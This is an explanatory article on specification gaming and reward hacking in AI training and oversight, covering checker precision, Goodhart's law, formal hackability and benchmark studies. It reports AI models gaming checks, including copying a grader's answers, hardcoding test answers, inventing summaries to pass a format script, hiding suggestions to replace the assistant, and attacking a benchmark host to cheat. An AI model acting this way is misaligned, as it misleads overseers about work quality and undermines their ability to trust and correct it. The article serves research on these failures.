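# Specification gaming and the reliability of checkers in AI training and oversight

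## Objectives, proxies and checkers

Specification gaming is behaviour by which an AI system scores highly on the measure its developers set without doing what they wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that draws on about 60 collected examples, describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers who work on training more often call it reward hacking. The measure usually comes from a checker, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker, another AI model or a human rater. Checkers make mistakes, and a system in training can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Even if it doesn't, a person who relies on a checker's verdict may be relying on a wrong one.

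### Why developers use proxies

The *true objective* of a task is what the people who set it want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Training needs something that a computer can calculate many thousands of times, so developers use a *proxy* instead, which is a measurable score or rule. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one) for code that works.

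*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical reasons. Human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Even a task that anyone can judge at a glance can be hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers spent two hours writing a formula to get a simulated robot to do a backflip. The formula multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on its height and some of its other movements. It produced a backflip, but a less elegant one than the robot learned when a person repeatedly picked the better of two video clips.

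A proxy must rank outputs in the same order as the true objective, but it need not measure that objective exactly. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve that order. They suggest the underlying cause is that a scoring rule compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

The *generator* is the system that produces the outputs; in training, researchers also call it the policy. A *checker* is anything that scores, accepts or rejects an output, and many papers call it a "verifier" or "oracle". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers and groups the checkers by how they work. Some compare a final answer with a reference answer. Some run the output, for example by executing a program against tests or putting a formal proof through a proof checker.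 Others are language models that read and judge the output.

Calling any of these checkers an "oracle" overstates its reliability. A checker that compares characters may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, although the two are equal. In one audit in Gupta and Joshi's review, four configurations of widely used software for checking mathematics accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Checkers can also accept answers they should reject. For example, researchers have got language-model judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon.

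### Training, selection and oversight

Developers use checkers at three points in the life of an output, and the same mistake has different consequences at each.

The first is training by *reinforcement learning*. The generator tries something and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make highly rewarded behaviour more probable. Nobody has to supply an example of the right behaviour. In a video game the reward can be the score. Where no score exists, developers can learn a reward from people's judgments, as OpenAI and DeepMind did for the backflip. A person saw two short clips of the robot and chose the one closer to a backflip. An algorithm then fitted a *reward model*, the function that best explained the person's choices so far. The robot trained against that function while the person kept judging the pairs about which the algorithm was least certain.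 The robot needed about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and some 70 hours of simulated experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the demonstration, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment; the reward model scored nearly all the rest with no person watching.

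Language-model developers use the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to score responses so that the difference in scores predicts which one the raters choose. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. During training, a penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge, whose errors then carry over into the reward.

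*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program where one can check the answer, chiefly in mathematics and coding. The generator produces a group of responses to one problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts two responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets a value of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the accepted responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If the checker accepts all eight or none, the rewards are identical and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. If one of the two accepted responses is wrong,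 it still gets +1.73. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies the checker's false acceptances along with its correct ones.

Selection optimises for the proxy without changing the generator. In *best-of-N* sampling, the developer draws N outputs for the same task and submits the one that the checker scores highest. If the checker only accepts or rejects, the developer can submit any accepted output. For example, a programmer might have a model write sixteen versions of a bug fix and keep one that passes the tests. The pressure towards the proxy grows with N.

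In oversight, the checker determines what happens to a finished output, such as whether a company merges the code or a mathematician believes the proof. The checker may also look at more than the finished output. Rogero describes AI monitors that screen the notes a model writes while it reasons and flag unintended behaviour. Wrongly accepting an output in training affects what the generator learns, while in oversight it lets faulty work through and harms whoever uses it.

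### How often a checker is right

Four quantities describe a checker that accepts or rejects. The *base rate*, p, is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct before any check. The *true acceptance rate*, β, is the probability that the checker accepts a correct output. The *false acceptance rate*, α, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it follows from the other three:

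precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Take 1,000 outputs with p = 0.5, β = 0.9 and α = 0.05.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 | 25 | 475 |
| Rejected | 50 | 475 | 525 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 475 accepted outputs, 450 are correct, so precision is 94.7%. Precision differs from β, though the two are easy to confuse. β is conditional on the output being correct, and a user who sees only the word "accepted" doesn't know whether it is. Precision also depends on the generator through p, so the same checker deserves less trust when it checks a weaker generator. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount.

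Real checkers can differ greatly from these round numbers. Gupta and Joshi report two measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They call α the false positive rate and 1 − β the false negative rate. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so β was 0.896 and the measured α was zero. A language-model checker had a β of 0.838 and an α of 0.336. Given 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, the rule-based checker would reject 52 correct answers and accept no wrong ones. The language model would accept 419 correct answers and 168 wrong ones, a precision of 71.4%. Someone who wants as many usable answers as possible may accept the language model's errors in return for its wider coverage elsewhere, but someone about to act on a single answer probably should not.

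When a checker returns a score, as a reward model does, α and β are defined only after someone sets an acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold lowers α and usually β.

All these quantities also depend on what counts as "correct". Gupta and Joshi point out that if the true objective includes valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance. Suppose that 90 of the 450 correct answers accepted in the table were lucky guesses. Precision is still 94.7% for a user who only needs the answer, but for a teacher, or a developer who hopes the method will carry over to harder problems, only 360 of the 475 acceptances count as correct, and precision is 75.8%.

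### Goodhart's law

Worry about proxies is older than machine learning. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regular statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

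*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can fail when it is used as a target. The simplest, called regressional, requires only noise. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality only 1 point above average, because choosing high scores selects partly for luck. Expected quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast.

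Their extremal case arises when selection reaches extreme values at which the measure's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal case, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. The last mechanism, adversarial, involves another party with goals of its own. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

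*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends largely on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. In some conditions further optimisation stops helping, and in others it makes the true result worse.

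### The boat and the claw

One of two early cases in the DeepMind collection that became standard examples comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers were training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the aim, as most people understand it, is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

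Krakovna and colleagues class the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, a small reward on the way to a goal that makes the goal easier to learn. Here the small rewards added up to more than the agent could get by finishing the race. People trying to win presumably hit targets as they completed the course, so it looked safe to assume that a high score meant a well-run race before anyone trained an agent on the score alone.

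The claw example comes from the 2017 work on human preferences. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and a person judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's researchers repaired the checker by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth. Before the repair, α must have been high for this kind of failure, whatever it was for ordinary clumsy attempts.

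The two failures have different causes. CoastRunners counted the boat's points correctly, but points were the wrong thing to count. The person watching the claw was looking for the right thing, a grasp, but mistakenly thought they saw one. More accurate observation would have prevented only the second failure.

Neither agent needed a plan. According to Rogero, simple learning algorithms found such behaviours more or less by accident, and training reinforced them because they scored well. Rogero's more recent cases look more deliberate. Coding agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

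A checker can be good enough for one purpose and unsafe for another. The checker in the table has a precision of 94.7%, which might satisfy someone who accepts an occasional output from a generator that has not been trained against the checker. But if its 25 wrong acceptances share a feature that a generator can learn to produce, training against the checker could make that feature common, and the 94.7% figure would no longer apply. We therefore need to ask separately when optimising against a checker will go wrong and when a checker's acceptance justifies trusting the output.

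## What counts as specification gaming

The boat that circled a lagoon for points and the claw that only seemed to grasp are clear cases of specification gaming because nobody wanted either result. Other cases are disputed, so any count of how often models game specifications depends on the definition used. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. This definition leaves open whose intention counts, and it also covers some ordinary mistakes.

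### Unintended and high-scoring

Developers and users can want different things, and so can users and their employers. A salesman might be glad if his AI assistant recorded a doubtful sale, even if his employer forbids recording such sales. It is sensible to go by the intention of whoever set the task that the score is supposed to measure. That is the developer for a reward in training, and usually the user or the deploying company for an instruction to a deployed assistant.

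People can also care about how an agent completes a task. In one task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 model came across a file with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them, finishing in two steps. The identifiers were correct but the method was not intended, so Thaman recorded the run as both a success and an exploit.

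The second part of the rule excludes failed attempts. *Tmax* (2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to recover a cipher's key by attacking the cipher. The agent instead imported the key from the program's internals, called its own solution cheating, and submitted it anyway. The run scored 0, so under the two-part rule it was not gaming. A developer worried about the agent's tendencies would presumably still want to count it. Thaman's benchmark does count some failures, classifying an attempt to crash the grader as an exploit even though it earns no credit.

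Neither part requires the system to know that it is gaming. The system steering the boat had no concept of a race. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploit episodes where the model's written reasoning was readable, and the model typically presented the exploit as a way to save effort. But written reasoning can omit what drove an action, so models may have been just as aware of gaming in the other 28%. If the definition required awareness, researchers could rarely establish it, and the standard examples would no longer qualify.

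Unintended behaviour that scores highly is specification gaming only if the score helps to explain the behaviour, either because training reinforced it for scoring well or because the model chose it to score well. If a model misreads a specification and writes a bug that the tests happen to miss, that is a false acceptance, but there is no reason to call it gaming. Researchers can test whether the score helps to explain a behaviour by changing what the checker rewards and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

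### Neighbouring failures

*Tampering* means raising the score by altering or reading the checker or its inputs instead of doing the task, as o3 did with the grader's answers. It is one form of gaming, but the boat raised its score without it. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels and place tampering with tests and logs in the last, where the system interferes with the means of oversight.

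They put *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them against the evidence, at the first level, where a model exaggerates surface features that go with a high score. Sycophancy counts as specification gaming when the model is scored on the user's approval but the developer wanted accuracy. A model could also learn to flatter by imitating human writing, in which case no score would explain the flattery.

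In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose developers reward a robot for fetching a red cup, and the cup always stands on the left during training. The robot may learn to fetch whatever is on the left, and it still earns its training rewards correctly because it does bring the red cup. Once somebody moves the cup, the robot brings the wrong object, and the same reward function would give it nothing. This behaviour is unintended but doesn't score highly, so the rule excludes it. However, Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking.

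Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during reinforcement learning, where the reward shapes the model's behaviour. A deployed model usually receives no reward and can tell how someone will judge its work only from the prompt and its surroundings. Reward hacking during training can still affect how a model behaves once deployed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code tailored to particular tests because training had rewarded it for doing so.

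### Cases near the boundary

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one unit test expected a wrong output. A program that passes every test must therefore violate the written specification, and they count it as gaming. But their prompt asks for a program that "matches the specification and passes all tests", which is impossible, and a model might reasonably assume that the test reflects what the client really wants. Tests often check for things that a task description leaves out. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026), two language models looked for such tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, and flagged 23% of the tasks.

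How strongly a result suggests specification gaming can depend on the model's instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming problems with contradictory tests. Under a looser prompt, which forbade changing the tests but did not say what to do about a wrong one, GPT-5 found a way to pass 92% of the time. When the prompt told it to stop and report any flawed test, it passed 1% of the time. o3 still passed 33% of the time under the stricter prompt. Most of GPT-5's passes under the looser prompt are therefore weak evidence of gaming, while o3's passes after an explicit order to stop are much stronger evidence.

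An invented summary that passes a check may not be specification gaming. In one example, an agent has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. The agent can read the script that will check its results, which requires three entries with the right file names and between 200 and 500 characters in each summary. An invented summary passes, though no user wants one. An honest entry of 200 characters explaining that the file was empty would also have passed, so the score alone doesn't explain the invention. In one published transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, saw that it checked only the format, and then made up a summary, which does point to gaming. A model that never opened the script may just have been filling in the required entries.

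When the researchers told models to leave out any impossible task, the rate at which they made up results fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, which was at 7%. Most models followed the instruction even though the script gives 0 to a results file with a missing entry.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins involved no apparent scheme. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

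The goblins count as gaming learned in training because nobody intended them, they scored well, and the score explains why the model produced them. No single answer need be wrong; OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and that the trouble was how often they appeared. The rule fits less well outside the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and that training later models on answers written by earlier ones can strengthen such a habit. The original reward did not apply to goblins in ordinary answers, so they are better described as a side effect of gaming. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and goblin mentions increased again in that model.

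An older medical case is the hardest to classify. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers on chest X-rays labeled for pneumonia and other conditions, without any reinforcement learning. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone gives 0.861.

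A pneumonia classifier trained on scans from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans pooled from both hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from a third source in Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. A separate network identified which of the hospitals a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. That doesn't prove that the pneumonia classifier used the same clue, but when the researchers resampled the data to make pneumonia much more common at one hospital than at the other, performance on pooled scans improved and the gain did not carry over to Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that classifiers similarly lost half their predictive performance on scans from new hospital systems.

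Rogero calls the pneumonia case reward hacking, but whether it is depends on what counts as the score. If the score is accuracy on the pooled scans, which stood in for accuracy at any hospital, then the classifier gamed it. If the score is agreement with the label on each scan, and the labels were mostly right, then the classifier learned the wrong lesson from a correct signal, which is goal misgeneralisation. In both cases, the classifier performs worse at a new hospital than it did in testing.

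### Gaming in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues applied their rule to eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a friendly or a hostile customer, then share a link for rating the assistant | Omitting the link more often for hostile customers |
| Data entry | Summarise three articles, one of which is missing | Passing the script without mentioning the missing article |
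| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding a suggestion to replace the email assistant more often than a suggestion to replace the Slack assistant |
| Sales | Record valid sales, which fall short of the quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy | Solve an easy problem with one wrong test | Passing every test |
| Coding, hard | Solve a hard problem with one wrong test | Passing every test |
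| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that the grader favours a particular wrong answer | Choosing that answer |
| Multiple choice, reward action | Choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one with a high reward | Choosing the misaligned action |

In the customer-service and email settings, the gaming rate is the difference in a model's behavior between two conditions. If a model omits the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20%. The comparison helps show whether the prospect of a bad rating explains the omission, though an assistant might also drop the link out of tact. It can't show whether any single conversation involved gaming. Because negative differences count as zero, chance variation also tends to push the average up.

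Some settings fit the definition only loosely. The email prompt doesn't mention a rating, so the researchers have to assume that the model is optimizing for one. The sales prompt makes the quota the "top priority" and only includes an instruction to "avoid" discounts over 10%, which a human employee might take as permission to make an exception. The researchers concede that ambiguities may remain, but argue that the intended behaviour can't have been too hard to work out, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate of specification gaming.

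Every frontier model gamed the specification some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking of developers may have changed since.

The study also compared four pairs of openly released models to measure the effect of *reasoning training*, which is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by giving the first this training. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms (a 170% rise would take a rate of 10% to 27%). The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. Rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part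 of the rise may come from greater competence, because some of the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in settings such as data entry to game them.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where it gamed less with more reasoning. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with low or high effort.

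The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to give models a way out of impossible tasks, such as a command to quit the coding problem. This greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. The second was to tell models not to use the particular exploit. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made much less difference in coding. The researchers expect it to work less well in practice, because a developer would have to know the exploit beforehand.

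### Whether more capable models game more

Rogero calls the evidence on this question mixed. Three benchmarks appear to give three different answers, but they measure different things.

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in 349 bug-fixing tasks and 103 programming problems. No honest solution could pass the altered tests, so any pass counts as cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks when a single expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent programming problems. Passing takes skill as well as willingness to cheat, so a weak model may have a low rate only because it can't find a way to pass.

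By contrast, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models, judged by their scores on a general multiple-choice exam, had smaller reward hacking gaps. This gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. The study gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

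That result is weaker evidence about gaming than it seems. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model fails. Better programmers fail fewer hidden tests, so the gap would shrink with capability even if every model were equally inclined to game. Zhao and colleagues found some blatant exploits, but these were rare. In one case, an agent's C compiler was a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed in combination, which the researchers do not consider deliberate.

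They also changed the checker, which helps separate the two explanations. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, so the agent could evidently do the work but had no reason to before. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, so the agent probably couldn't do that work.

Thaman measures something closer to inclination, because an honest solution exists and the benchmark records exploits separately from success. Capability explains little of the variation in exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded on similar shares of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits while o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is only about 0.26. The type of training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero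 share a base model, but R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the result is consistent with the four pairs in the eight-setting study.

There is therefore little real conflict. More capable models are better at finding a way past a checker when a task has no honest solution, but they also have less need to do so when it has one. How often they take unnecessary shortcuts depends heavily on how their developer trained them.

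Findings on task difficulty also appear to conflict. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, whereas Thaman found more exploits on harder variants. Zhong's tasks can never be passed honestly, and a complicated codebase may make cheating harder too. Thaman's harder variants lengthened a typical honest solution from 12 steps to 23 but left the available exploits unchanged. No model's exploit rate fell, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

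Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, a small change on its own, but later evidence suggests that a model's clean record on moderate tasks is a poor predictor of its behaviour on hard ones. Rogero cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

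## When an imperfect measure can be optimised safely

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict test for whether a proxy can be optimised without risk. The test applies whatever system does the optimising, whereas rates of gaming describe particular models on particular tasks. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that A has the higher expected proxy reward and B has the higher expected true reward. A system that moved from B to A would then improve on the proxy while getting worse on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as hackable, so a safe proxy can give equal reward to some policies that differ in true reward.

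The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true values are [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, is safe. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it includes at least one more room from the attic and bedroom. The other set can make up at most one room by including the kitchen, so it can match the first set's true value but not exceed it. The proxy [1, 0, 0], which counts only the attic, is hackable. It gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner values these at 1 and 2.

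A proxy can also go wrong by treating unequal things as equal. If the rooms are worth [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, it isn't, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but are worth less (2.5 to 3). The proxy is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell whether it was safe without knowing the true values fairly well.

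### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

Even the proxy [1, 1, 0] stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. A scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9), but B is worth more to the owner (1.9 versus 1).

For nearly every proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A policy's visit counts are how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation, usually with less weight on later visits. Expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so it is linear in the counts. If we treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Two reward functions that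 rank policies differently have different directions, so some step always raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Policies that can randomise fill a solid region, so from any point inside it, a small step in that direction leads to another possible policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. A constant proxy is safe because it gives the system nothing to optimise. The same restriction applies to the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still contain small solid regions of policy space.

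A finite set of policies is different because its points are isolated, so there may be no two with the bad step between them. The robot that chooses among eight sets of rooms is one example. If at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, every true reward has at least one safe proxy over that set that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually rotating the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. Some pair must tie before any pair reverses, and the reward at that point is a safe proxy. However, the proof doesn't make such a proxy easy to find, and it is little reason for confidence about language models, which normally sample their words at random.

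### Less demanding tests

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable if some behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true value, even if no system would find that behaviour. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They worry more about simple behaviours of this kind. A system might find one early in training, leading its developers to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

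Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that this definition fails to separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that never had anything to do with the goal. Optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, for example, gives a bad result, but no proxy has been hacked. They argue that a useful definition must also set a level of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacking, which this one doesn't.

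Both definitions rely on a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the researchers' simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with lower commuting time. When the researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the vehicles on the ramps stopped completely.

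*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a more demanding threshold, under which a proxy is misspecified if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the best possible policy. The cleaning robot example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose that the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, so its average true value is 1.5, and that a robot trained on a proxy never cleans a room the proxy doesn't reward.

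| Test | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, robot picks a fixed set of rooms | Safe | Hackable |
| Skalse and colleagues, robot can randomise | Hackable | Hackable |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Safe (2 against 1.5) | Hackable (1 against 1.5) |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Misspecified (2 against 3) | Misspecified (1 against 3) |

Both proxies correlate with the true reward under the base policy, at about 0.82 and 0.58. For a developer deciding whether to optimise at all, comparison with the base policy seems the most useful test, because keeping that policy is the realistic alternative. The test is lenient, though, because a proxy can pass by yielding a tiny improvement while forgoing a large one, and a poor base policy is easy to beat. Failing a test doesn't make a proxy worthless. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that a proxy with a very bad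 optimum may need correcting at only a few points. Their method locates these points by asking people to compare the optimised behaviour with that of a reference policy.

### What selection does to error

The robot's proxies were systematically wrong, but a measure can also be right on average and wrong by chance about particular outputs. If a score is again the sum of true value and an independent error, both standard normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3.

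| Number of candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value if we could select on true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Smith and Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It is the regressional type among the four Goodhart mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish; the others are extremal, causal and adversarial. The average gap between the chosen candidate's score and its true value grows with the number of candidates, from 1.1 points with ten to 2.7 with 10,000, even though no individual score is biased before the selection.

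When both distributions are normal with mean zero, the expected true value of an output is its score multiplied by

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

Here the factor is one half. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the factor would be one quarter, and the best of 1,000 would score about 6.5 and be worth about 1.6. Someone who knows the factor can multiply every score by it and will no longer be disappointed on average. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the top scorer is still the best choice.

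Correcting for noise does change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose output A scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and output B scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5, while true values have a variance of 1 as before. The expected true value is then 1 for A and 2 for B. Selecting on the raw score picks A, and a long search will increasingly turn up outputs on which the measure is unreliable.

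When a measure is equally noisy for every candidate, selecting harder on it always improves the true result, though by less than the scores improve. If the true result rises and then falls as optimisation increases, equal noise alone does not explain it.

### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers usually express the amount of optimisation as the distance between the optimised system and its starting point. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the original model gives output x with probability Q(x) and the optimised model gives it with probability P(x), then

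KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If a model always gives an answer that it used to give half the time, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it always gives an answer that it used to give once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats. The penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point in RLHF is usually a multiple of this quantity. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 5.9 nats when N is 1,000.

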